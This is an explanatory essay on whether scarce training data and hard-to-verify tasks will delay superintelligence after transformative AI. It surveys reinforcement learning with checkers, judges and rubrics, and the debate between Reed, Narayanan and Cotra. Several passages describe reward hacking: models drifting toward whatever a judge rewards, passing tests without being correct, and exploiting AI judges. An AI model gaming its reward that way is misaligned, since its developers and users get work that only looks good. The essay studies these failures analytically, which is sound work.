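# Could training data and verifiability slow the step from transformative AI to superintelligence?

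## What the question is and how a model learns from a score

Artificial intelligence has improved unevenly. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the German technology outlet Heise, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found the greatest progress in mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and autonomous operation. It also found that developers increasingly get their gains from post-training, the refinement of a model after it has learned from its main body of data. Much of post-training consists of having the model attempt problems and scoring its attempts. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the scoring by comparing a final number with the known answer or running the code against a set of tests.

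Most human work offers no such check. No program can grade a merger negotiation, and a drug trial takes years to produce results. So after AI becomes good enough to transform the economy, a lack of training data and scores could stop or greatly slow its progress toward surpassing people at everything else.

### Which step is in dispute

*Transformative AI* means AI that affects the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition does not specify how the AI compares with a person. *Superintelligence* means AI that clearly surpasses the best humans, or large human organisations, at nearly all cognitive tasks.

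People often use a third term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), alongside these two. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of AI progress beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define an AGI as a system that performs like the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they say the first one will already be superhuman at many of them. Their bar for superintelligence, which they call ASI, is much higher. An ASI would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that matched human experts at everything but never exceeded them would fall between AGI and ASI.

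AI could become transformative by getting cheaper, without getting more capable. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A fall that large could remake much of office work even if the best systems stopped improving tomorrow. The arrival of transformative AI would therefore be weak evidence, on its own, that superintelligence was close.

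The dispute is about what happens once AI does much of the economy's work, or much of the work of the laboratories that build AI. An AI used throughout the economy encounters real customers and failures every day, and its developers may be able to learn from them, whereas an AI that has automated only its own laboratory has little to practise on besides AI research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides the future into three phases: continued scaling until AI matches humans at AI research, then a software intelligence explosion (accelerating progress driven by AIs improving AI software, with little growth in hardware), then broad deployment, in which AI learns thousands of separate occupations. A shortage of training data could be harmless in one phase and serious in the next.

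### From imitation to reinforcement

A model is first trained to predict the next word fragment, or "token", in an enormous body of mostly human text. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, classes this as imitation learning, because it pushes the model towards recreating patterns in what people wrote. A *learning signal* is any information used in training to distinguish better outputs from worse ones. At this stage the signal is the text itself, and whatever the author wrote next counts as right.

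Developers then usually fine-tune the model on demonstrations, such as questions paired with good answers or problems paired with worked solutions. The calculations are much the same as before, but the material is narrower. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model to imitate thousands of long chains of reasoning before training it further.

R1 was then trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody needs to have written the solution beforehand. Toner points out that this matters for getting past human level because predicting human text naturally converges on human performance, whereas there was no reason for AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, to stop at that level.

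A score can rate the end result of a piece of work (*outcome feedback*) or the steps that led to it (*process feedback*). Training can also mix the two. For example, *Milestones over Outcome* (2026) describes training a model on geometry problems and rewarding it for reaching checkable sub-goals along the way.

A *verifiable* (or checkable) task is one whose result a program can mark right or wrong cheaply and reliably, and *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, RLVR for short, rewards the model when such an automatic check passes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard list of domains:

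- mathematics, where algebra software or a proof assistant checks the work
- code, where tests run
- formal logic, where a program checks the proof
- factual questions, where a database holds the answer
- games, where somebody wins

Developers like automatic grading mostly because it scales. If people must grade every attempt, Toner notes, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay graders for, and fewer people are able to grade harder problems. With automatic grading, the limit is computing power. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that the environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts can run; and rewardable, so that attempts can be scored.

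In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a law that how easily AI can learn a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He names five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check correlates tightly with real quality, and solutions can be ranked by degree rather than only passed or failed. His evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also remarks that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This somewhat undercuts his evidence, because it means the historical record consists largely of tasks that people picked because they could score them. The record shows that AI masters tasks that are easy to score, but it is much weaker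 evidence about tasks that are hard to score.

### One update, worked through

A popular method of reinforcement learning for language models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for its mathematical model DeepSeekMath. The model answers the same question several times, and the method compares each answer with the average of its group. In the version that *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) uses, the rule is:

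adjustment = (score − group mean) ÷ max(1, standard deviation of the group's scores)

For example, an automatic checker might pass the first and fourth of four answers to one problem and fail the other two. The scores are then 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the mean is 0.5. A judge, human or AI, might grade the same answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and give them 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The mean is again 0.5. The standard deviation is below 1 in both cases, so the divisor is 1.

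| Answer | Checker's score | Adjustment | Judge's score | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| D | 1 | +0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Training on the checker's scores makes A and D more likely and B and C less likely. Training on the judge's scores makes A more likely and C and D less likely, and does not change how likely B is. The effect on D is opposite in the two cases because the checker and the judge score it differently.

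The training objective multiplies the adjustment by the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio has moved by a set margin in the favoured direction, moving it further doesn't increase the objective. This limits how much a single batch can change the model. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

If all four answers get the same score, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens when a model fails every attempt at a very hard task marked pass or fail. A judge who gives partial credit could still score those attempts differently.

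*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the more usual formula, which divides by the standard deviation itself. The checker's adjustments then become +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the judge's become roughly +1.6, 0, −1.1 and −0.5. Small differences between the judge's scores now affect training as much as the checker's pass-or-fail results do, even when the judge is wrong.

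Finally, outcome feedback gives every token in an answer the same adjustment, including the tokens of any mistaken step in a solution that reached the right answer by luck. Process feedback can direct most of the penalty at the mistake. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a variant in which each token's adjustment is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. Suppose a solution has two sound steps followed by a bad one, with normalised scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. Tokens in the first step get +0.5, those in the second get 0, and those in the third get −0.5.

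The rule does not depend on where the scores come from. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* writes the formula with ones and zeros from a verifier, and *OR Else* (2026) writes essentially the same formula with scores from a *reward model*, a model trained on judgements, usually human preferences, to score another model's outputs. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran training with a verifier and with a reward model while keeping the optimiser fixed. The optimiser was PPO, an older relative of GRPO that estimates the baseline with a second network instead of a group average.

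So reinforcement learning can run without an automatic checker, because it works with any numerical score, even a mistaken one. Suppose the judge gave answer A its 0.8 because A was confident and well laid out, though its conclusion was wrong. The update would make A more likely by the same amount as if A had earned that score with a correct conclusion. Over many thousands of updates, a model can drift towards whatever the judge scores highly. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to track.

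Automatic checks are open to reward hacking too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says RLVR avoids the errors of a reward model and lists only one failure mode, solutions that pass the check without being correct. This is more likely when the tests cover little. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write software, treats every available check as a proxy for what the user wants. Tests are easy to run in bulk and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of the user's intent. AI judges can also be run in bulk and capture more of the intent, but a model can learn to exploit them as it gets stronger. Expert reviewers capture the intent and are hard to fool, but there are never enough of them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites work that found a "reliability cliff", a sharp drop in agreement with the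 truth as soon as the reward can no longer be checked mechanically. Most of the argument is about how steep that drop is, and for which tasks and judges.

### What can be missing

"Running out of data" can mean several different things. Forethought, crediting the distinction to Herbie Bradley, separates them:

- **Quantity** is more of the same: more encyclopaedia articles, or more programming exercises at the present level of difficulty.
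- **Quality** is better demonstrations of skills the data already contains, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems.
- **Coverage** is knowledge or skill that the data lacks altogether, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

The "data wall" that Genewein and colleagues describe is mainly a problem of quantity, because models have been growing faster than the supply of new text worth training on. Coverage is a separate problem, and having a lot of data can hide it. A company might own a million finished financial spreadsheets and have no record of how an analyst builds one. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks most work is like this, with plenty written about the task and hardly any record of someone doing it. If he is right, a machine that generates endless new algebra problems relieves the shortage of algebra problems but doesn't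 supply the missing data on how factory work is done.

"Not verifiable" can mean three things. Some results are *hard to check*. Wei's example is an essay, where fact-checking every statement may take longer than writing it did. Other results are *slow to check*. A new diet can be proposed in a sentence, but it would take years to learn whether it benefits a population. For some questions there is *no agreed standard*. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives ethical deliberation as a case with no ground truth for a mechanical check to use.

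Toner shows that how easily an answer can be checked depends on more than whether the question has a right answer. Whether a certain reaction pathway yields a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. It is easy to check whether a poem fits given constraints, even though there is no single correct poem.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Preparation and extra labour can make a hard check easy. Wei observes that an answer key or a good set of tests makes a tedious check trivial. Extra labour can't make a ten-year health effect appear in a week, so a slow check requires waiting, a trustworthy simulation, or an early sign that predicts the result. Where no standard exists, someone has to decide whose judgement counts. That decision can then be applied repeatedly through a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for scoring answers that have no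 single right version.

### Three views and four questions

Reed argues that AI companies lack the practice material and feedback to train models for most kinds of work, that only slow and costly deployment in the real economy will supply them, and that superintelligence will have to wait for it. Another view is that people's and AIs' judgements of open-ended work and its results are good enough to train on, so the lack of an automatic checker is a minor obstacle. Forethought expects data shortages to slow progress towards superintelligence but not to stop that progress from accelerating.

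These views part on four questions.

1. Do skills that a model learns on checkable tasks carry over to tasks of other kinds?
2. Can a model learn to surpass the people or AIs who judge it?
3. Can simulation replace slow real-world experience, or can companies gather that experience quickly?
4. Is AI research itself checkable enough for AIs to speed it up?

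## The view that missing feedback will delay superintelligence

### One rule and two questions

Wei presented his verifier's law as good news in 2025. Quick checks let a model learn from many attempts, and Wei thinks this speed of iteration explains why the digital world has advanced much faster than the physical one. His best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes a solution, checks it and tries again. It handles problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. A program can measure any proposed packing, so AlphaEvolve can keep searching for a better one as long as it has computing power.

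Wei's rule also leads him to expect a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others, though he names no point at which training becomes impossible. By itself, the rule predicts that AI will master negotiation later than algebra, but not how much later, or whether developers can make negotiation easier to check in the meantime.

Toner asks in which areas beyond mathematics and coding developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how much training in the automatically graded areas will improve a model's performance everywhere else. She thinks at least one of the answers has to be favourable for AI to keep advancing rapidly. For example, if developers find a way to grade legal work automatically, they can train a model on it in bulk. They won't need to do this if training on algebra also makes the model better at legal work.

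Toner saw some progress on both. Developers can ask an AI to grade almost anything, but they have to test whether its grades are any good for each kind of task. They could also ask users of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to press a tick or a cross when the agent finishes. But that produces a lot of data only once agents are good enough for people to use them often, and in 2025 Toner thought they weren't. On spillover, reasoning models seemed to have learned from mathematics and code how to notice a mistake and go back, which is useful in any field.

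She herself guessed that automatic grading would work for only a small share of what people want from AI, and that models would generalise well enough to learn much of the rest from hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples per field. She didn't know how broad a field would be. One set of examples might teach a model to be a personal assistant, or the developer might need separate sets for booking flights, scheduling meetings and preparing a daily briefing. If fields are narrower, developers would need more sets of examples, and covering the economy would take longer.

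### Reed's argument

Reed is pessimistic on both counts. His *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026) argues against the expectation that AI will surpass people at everything soon after it takes over AI research. In *Automating AI Research*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) puts the chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Reed disputes what people expect to happen after that. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, predicts that the full automation of coding will lead within a year to systems far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Reed doubts that a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers, largely cut off from the economy, could work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a Fortune 500 company.

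He reasons as follows:

1. A model gets good at most things only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example won't fix this, because in most cases there are no examples.
4. Simulation won't fix it either, because an isolated laboratory can't tell whether it is succeeding, and because some of the information doesn't exist until people and markets react.
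5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy.

Reed bases the claim about practice on how uneven AI's skills are. A model that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam would still consistently lose at noughts and crosses. He takes this as evidence against a single general intelligence that improves every skill as it grows. He also looks at how developers add skills. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers, describes each environment as a week's work by one engineer to fix one failure of a leading model.

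The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the same pattern in the market for training data in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Mercor and Surge, which recruit experts to produce such data, advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic merger paperwork. By his account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write out examples, rubrics and their own reasoning, and the business earns billions of dollars a year. If skill carried over freely from one task to another, AI companies would have little reason to buy training data on formatting Word files. But the spending only shows that training on specific tasks is useful, and a company might buy the data because that is quicker than waiting for a more general model.

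Reed means a shortage of records of people doing the work. He compares today's training to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. A model could learn to predict what a commentator would write next and still be unable to pick the winning move. His other example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes compellingly about Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed attributes this to training that rewarded advice for looking good, whether or not the advice wins games.

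Code is different because a program is text, so the internet holds the finished work as well as opinions about it. Reed asks how far AI coding would have come, with today's researchers and computing power, if the internet had never existed. He guesses that progress would have required tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other work is now in the position coding would have been in without the internet.

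One reply is that people learn from far less data, so a better learning algorithm could too. Dwarkesh estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. At 100 trillion, that is 500,000 times as much. He also argues that bigger models won't close the gap. In the published equations for how a model's error falls with scale, one term shrinks as the model grows and a separate term shrinks as the data grows. An infinitely large model would eliminate only the first term, which by his calculation would cut the data needed for a given error only about tenfold. Closing the gap would therefore take a different way of learning. Reed thinks even this wouldn't be enough, because an algorithm that learns a thousand times more from each example still can't learn when there are no examples.

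Reed also argues that the laboratory could not make its own examples, because it could not tell good ones from bad. He imagines a future Claude trying to make its successor better at becoming president, with only a become-president test to guide it. That test would be somebody's guess at what wins elections. Reed notes that even in coding, the maintainers of real software would reject almost half of the benchmark solutions that automatic graders accept. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a laboratory improved its models against its own tests, their scores would climb towards superintelligence while the models got little better at anything outside the tests.

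Reed has a further reason to distrust simulation, which he calls more fundamental and also more speculative. He takes it from the economist Friedrich Hayek, and in a footnote credits Ludwig von Mises with having the idea first. Reed argues that whether a product is good depends on what millions of people do when they can buy it. That information doesn't exist until the product is offered to them, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't include it.

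Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy with the help of online discussions, but about five minutes into the game his plan no longer predicts what happens. He expects much the same to happen to an AI that spends a year improving itself in a data centre and then starts acting in the outside world.

Herbie Bradley had already made a version of the argument in a series of tweets. According to Reed, who quotes him, Bradley argued against picturing an AI laboratory as a black box in which AI can improve "with no outside dependencies". Reed also credits Bradley with the point that work may change as AI takes over parts of it. A company that kept its models out of the economy might then be preparing them for jobs that had since changed.

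### Narayanan's speed limit

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, debated a similar claim with Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. He thinks AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast it can improve. For example, an agent that books travel has to encounter real failures to learn from them. Its developer has to wait for those failures to happen, and customers may not be willing to put up with them.

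Narayanan adds that errors do more harm in some jobs than in others. A shopping agent that buys the wrong thing does more harm than a research assistant that writes a bad paragraph. Reinforcement learning depends on many failed attempts, and it's hard to let a shopping agent fail thousands of times with real money. Narayanan argues more generally in a set of slides that learning from the internet is over and that AI now needs to learn by doing.

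He also argued that running a company successfully means having an edge over competitors, and an AI that every company can use gives none of them an edge. Meanwhile, people's jobs shift towards whatever AI can't yet do, which is close to Bradley's point about changing work. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, agreed that the standard would keep moving. But she pointed out that people without AI would still be uncompetitive, and that human chief executives might end up approving whatever their AI decided. People could therefore fall behind AI even if superhuman business skill is hard to define.

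Narayanan is better known for a separate set of claims about the economy, which he set out again in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), from AI as Normal Technology. Factory owners took 40 years to learn how to reorganise production around electricity, and he expects organisations to take decades to adapt to AI. But AI can be very capable before anyone adopts it, so slow adoption delays superintelligence only if AI has to learn from being in use, which is the point in dispute. Narayanan also says his account holds unless some discontinuity, such as AI recursively improving itself, makes the future unlike the past. The history of electricity therefore can't settle what would happen after such a discontinuity.

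### From "no records" to "no quick way to make them"

Most of Reed's premises are empirical. People could find out whether models need practice at each skill, whether companies hold the right data, and whether tests in the laboratory predict success outside it. Reed admits that his claim about the companies' data is partly a guess, and outsiders would struggle to check it. The point about zero examples is simple arithmetic and is correct wherever the number really is zero.

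The argument's weakest step is inferring from today's lack of records that nobody can make them quickly. The games Reed discusses show the problem. AlphaZero learned chess from games it played against itself, not from commentary or an archive of human games. Dominion also has complete rules, so a programmer could build a simulator in which a model plays millions of games. Claude's weakness at Dominion suggests that reading about a game is poor training for playing it, not that proper training would be hard to arrange. Twilight Imperium would be harder because players bargain with each other, and a real company or war has no rulebook. If the games are only analogies, as Reed can fairly say, then they give no evidence that practice material for real jobs is slow to produce.

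AI companies can also pay for records. Dwarkesh thinks they can quite easily train models on the common tasks of software engineers, analysts and accountants. The models learn inefficiently, but this matters little because a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions.

If an hour of expert work costs $50, the 10 billion hours at the low end of Reed's guess about programming without the internet would cost roughly $500 billion. An industry that sold $5 billion of data a year would need a century to supply that much, and one ten times the size would need ten years. This seems to support Reed's view, especially as he thinks most kinds of work are in the same position. But the code on the internet wasn't written as training material, and experts who write examples to fix known failures should need far fewer hours, though nobody knows how many fewer.

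Reed concedes part of this in his footnotes. He writes that an AI company could build factories and hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors on the job. He thinks this would be very expensive, and that the company would still have to move at the pace of its involvement in the real economy. This conclusion is weaker than the one he starts with, because AI would no longer have to spread through small shops, schools and Siemens before it could surpass people. One rich company would have to spend heavily for some time, and Reed doesn't estimate how long.

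Sample efficiency also matters much more when examples are few than when there are none. Cotra suggests that ten million practice runs on video games might cut the real-world data a model needs to become a lawyer from ten million examples to ten thousand. If law firms could supply 100 finished cases a day, collecting ten million would take about 270 years, and collecting ten thousand would take 100 days. Cotra's figures are only illustrations, but they show how a model could need real-world data, as Reed says, without needing long to collect it. If each case took years to finish, the delay would be longer, however few cases the model needed.

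Reed doubts that an isolated laboratory could develop such an efficient learner. He says its researchers would need a varied set of real problems to compare learning algorithms. But they could at least measure how fast a model learns any subject they had kept out of its training. Narayanan mentions tests in which a model has to learn an unfamiliar language from a phrasebook. Cotra warns that it's hard to confirm that a model doesn't already know the material. A company that controls its own training data can check this more easily than an outsider can. Reed's doubt comes down to whether a model that learns languages quickly would also learn management quickly, which is a fair question.

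Reed's argument about markets is weaker than it seems, because people lack the same information. No human founder knows what customers will do with a product that doesn't exist yet, but somebody still wins each game of Twilight Imperium. To surpass the best companies, an AI would have to guess better than they do, or learn faster from its first customers. Superintelligence doesn't require a perfect business plan, though Reed gives good reason to doubt that an AI could devise one inside a data centre.

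### What would refute it

Reed denies that automating AI research will quickly bring superhuman skill in other fields. He expects a slow, laborious process of deployment and data collection instead. He still thinks superintelligence is possible, says the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years, and believes current AI could already help people design better drones faster. When he recorded the essay for an audio version in August 2026, he left the argument essentially unchanged. If he is right, governments that concentrate on what AI companies do internally may be looking in the wrong place. Those who hold detailed records of real work, such as European industry, would also have more bargaining power than they realise.

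The clearest refutation would be an AI that outperformed a field's practitioners in real use, even though its developer had neither deployed AI in that field nor bought data from them. Narayanan accepts much the same test of his speed limit. He told Cotra that the most convincing experiment would be to develop a real-world capability purely or mostly in a laboratory, and gave the examples of self-driving, wedding planning, and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. Significant carry-over from games to more open-ended tasks, or a truly convincing simulation, would also count against his view. Higher benchmark scores alone wouldn't count against Reed's view, since he expects an isolated laboratory to achieve those anyway.

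Cotra also asked about a general personal assistant that could send emails and book flights without special preparation. Narayanan said it would significantly change his view of how quickly AI will affect the world. It would be weaker evidence against Reed's view, because the developer might have trained the assistant on many real errands. As Cotra notes, outsiders don't know what the companies' models were trained on. They could therefore recognise a clear refutation of Reed's view only if the developer disclosed its training data.

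Reed could also be right that models need practice but wrong that this need will delay superintelligence for long. That would be the case if a company could buy or record data in a field new to it, have its model outperform the people who work there within months, and repeat this in one field after another.

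## The view that judgements by people and AIs are signal enough

This view challenges Reed's claim that an isolated laboratory can't tell good work from bad in most fields. It holds that AI models can learn from judgements by people or other AIs, as people learn law, management and writing without an automatic checker. A senior lawyer reads a trainee's draft contract, strikes out a clause and explains why, often years before a court tests the wording. Editors and managers teach in much the same way, and they are sometimes wrong.

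The comparison with people is imperfect, because a model needs far more corrections than a trainee does, and no law firm will mark hundreds of thousands of drafts. The view therefore holds only if developers can turn a limited amount of human judgement into a score that a machine can give cheaply and often.

### How good a score has to be

Since reinforcement learning works with any score, a judge doesn't have to prove that an answer is right. If the scores favour the better attempts more often than not, many small updates should add up to an improvement.

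*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with a checker that makes random mistakes. The outcome depends on the share of correct answers that the checker passes, minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. This difference is 1 for a perfect checker and 0.3 for one that passes 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. As long as the difference is above zero, training drives out the wrong answers, and the checker's mistakes mainly slow this down. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero the wrong answers take over.

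This calculation uses a single error rate for all wrong answers. Reward hacking is still possible if a judge catches most wrong answers but passes nearly all the long, confident ones.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, prove a related result for work that is better or worse by degrees. Suppose a model writes two answers and a judge picks one. On average, the pick improves on a randomly chosen answer by

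gain = average difference in quality × judge's skill

The judge's skill is the rate at which it picks the better answer, minus one half, weighting each pair by its difference in quality. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, two answers typically differ by 0.2, and the judge is right 60% of the time however large the difference. Its skill is then 0.1, and the gain is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A perfect judge has a skill of 0.5 and a gain of 0.1. Motwani and colleagues show that a small enough training update improves the model in proportion to this gain, so the judge that is right 60% of the time produces a fifth as much progress per update as the perfect one.

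The weighting can make a big difference, because a judge has to be better than chance on the largest differences in quality. Suppose a judge compares ten pairs of contracts. In nine pairs, one contract is better by 0.1, and the judge picks it. In the tenth, one contract is excellent and the other is worthless, a difference of 1, and the judge picks the worthless one. This judge is right 90% of the time, but its skill is slightly below zero, so training on its choices would make the contracts worse.

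The proof also covers only a small step from the current model, and Motwani and colleagues don't claim that it guarantees success in practical training. A judge who is reliable on the current model's answers may become unreliable as training changes those answers.

### Turning preferences into scores

To build a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. The reward model learns to give each answer a number, r, that predicts their choices. The usual formula comes from work that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

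P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B get the same score, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If A scores one point more, the chance is 73%, and if A scores two points more, it is 88%. The chance depends only on the difference, so scores of 7 and 6 give the same chance as scores of 1 and 0.

Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. Suppose A leads by one point. If a person picks A, which the formula gave a 73% chance, training widens the lead a little. If the person picks B, which had a 27% chance, training narrows the lead by nearly three times as much. When 73 out of 100 people prefer A, these changes cancel out at a lead of one point. The method can therefore learn from people who disagree with each other, and the size of the lead reflects how much they disagree.

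Once trained, the reward model can score answers that nobody has read, so a limited number of human judgements can supply the scores for a much longer training run. Comparisons are also useful when every attempt fails. An untrained simulated robot never manages a backflip, but a viewer can say which of two attempts looks more like one.

Reward models tend to favour superficial features such as length and formatting, and they need many comparisons, according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A reward model also gives no reason for its score, so a developer can't easily see whether it is rewarding good legal reasoning or neat headings.

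### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric sets out the reasons for a judgement as a list of weighted criteria. Suppose a letter advising a tenant should give the right deadline (weight 5), explain the tenant's options (weight 3) and avoid jargon (weight 2). A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the letter meets each criterion. If it meets the first two but is full of jargon, its score is (5 + 3) ÷ 10 = 0.8.

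Gunjal and colleagues give a real example from medicine. A man weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends starting with about 150. The rubric gives 5 points for using the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 and 4 for explaining why the first dose should be partial. Smaller items for the calculation steps, the patient's data and the severity of his condition bring the total to 22. An answer that ignores the risk of overcorrection loses a point.

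A rubric can list all the right considerations and still give them the wrong weights. An answer that uses the formula and the patient's data correctly, but then recommends all 780 units at once without mentioning the risk, gets 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 points, or 0.32. A short answer that recommends about 150 units and explains why gets 9 points, or 0.41. The safe answer scores higher, but by less than most doctors would like. If the dangerous answer also noted that the condition was severe and called for caution, it would gain 2 points and tie with the safe one.

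Rubrics are especially useful when a model rarely does everything right. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) tested leading models on 75 prompts with rubrics written by experts, and the best model met every criterion on only 40.4% of the prompts. This is partly because each criterion is another chance to fail. A model that meets each of 20 independent criteria 95% of the time will meet all 20 only 36% of the time. A pass-or-fail score would give zero both to an answer that met 19 criteria and to one that met none, so *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards each criterion separately.

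Experts can write the rubrics, but they are expensive. Asking a language model for a rubric is cheap, but *Deep Research as Rubric* warns that the resulting criteria mostly test whether an answer is clear and coherent. In the paper's own method, a model first researches the subject and then bases the criteria on what it finds.

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with rubrics as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks, including clinical advice, scientific explanation and creative writing. It also proposes a way to use a rubric without a judge. One copy of a model receives the question and the rubric, and another receives only the question. Training pushes the second copy's word choices towards those of the first, so it learns to answer as if it had the rubric too.

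The broadest account of the field is a 2026 survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, by Chen, Han and colleagues. It finds that researchers working on evaluation, reinforcement learning and safety arrived at rubrics, which are checklists of separate criteria, largely independently. It also cites evidence that rubrics consistently outperform reward models that give a single score. Its examples include medicine, law, finance, instruction following and factual accuracy, so the method isn't confined to one subject. But a survey of published methods will contain more successes than failures, because researchers seldom publish failed training runs. The survey also has a chapter on how rubrics fail, which covers poorly written criteria, judges that don't apply them faithfully and possible limits in principle.

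### Judging the steps

The early experiments with process feedback were in mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues used labels for individual steps of a solution. One reason for this work is what Chen and colleagues call "spurious reasoning", where a model reaches the right answer by faulty logic.

Step labels are expensive to produce, as Gunjal and colleagues note, but they are attractive outside mathematics because experts can give them before the outcome is known, and luck doesn't distort them. A senior doctor can tell a junior that she should have ordered a blood test before prescribing, whether or not the patient recovers. But this feedback is only as good as the doctor's idea of sound practice, and medicine has had to abandon many practices that experts once thought sound.

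### A trained judge of proofs

Written proofs are a demanding test of trained judges because they often have no final number to check, and standard proof-checking software works only on proofs in a formal language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and used its scores to train a model that writes them.

1. They collected 17,503 problems, mostly from mathematical competitions, and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0.
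2. They trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and give it a score. The closer its score was to the mathematicians' score, the larger its reward.
3. The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. So mathematicians also rated a set of the verifier's reports, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. Adding its rating to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, without making the scores less accurate.
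4. They trained the proof-writing model with the verifier's score as its reward.
5. As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to spot. The team then ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check the faults it reported. A proof in which no run found a real fault got a 1. If enough reports giving the lowest score stood up to checking, the proof got that score. The team discarded the unclear cases or passed them to mathematicians. These labels then served to train the verifier further.

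In the last two rounds, the automatic procedure in stage 5 replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

The proof-writing model also had to assess its own work. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a mark for an honest and accurate self-assessment, so it gained a little by admitting a mistake and much more by fixing it. If it wrote a fatally flawed proof, it got 0 for calling the proof perfect and 0.24 for accurately admitting the flaws. If it wrote a correct proof and recognised it as correct, it got 1.

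The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the judge used to train the model. The proofs took a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 candidate proofs and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before the first of up to 16 rounds of revision.

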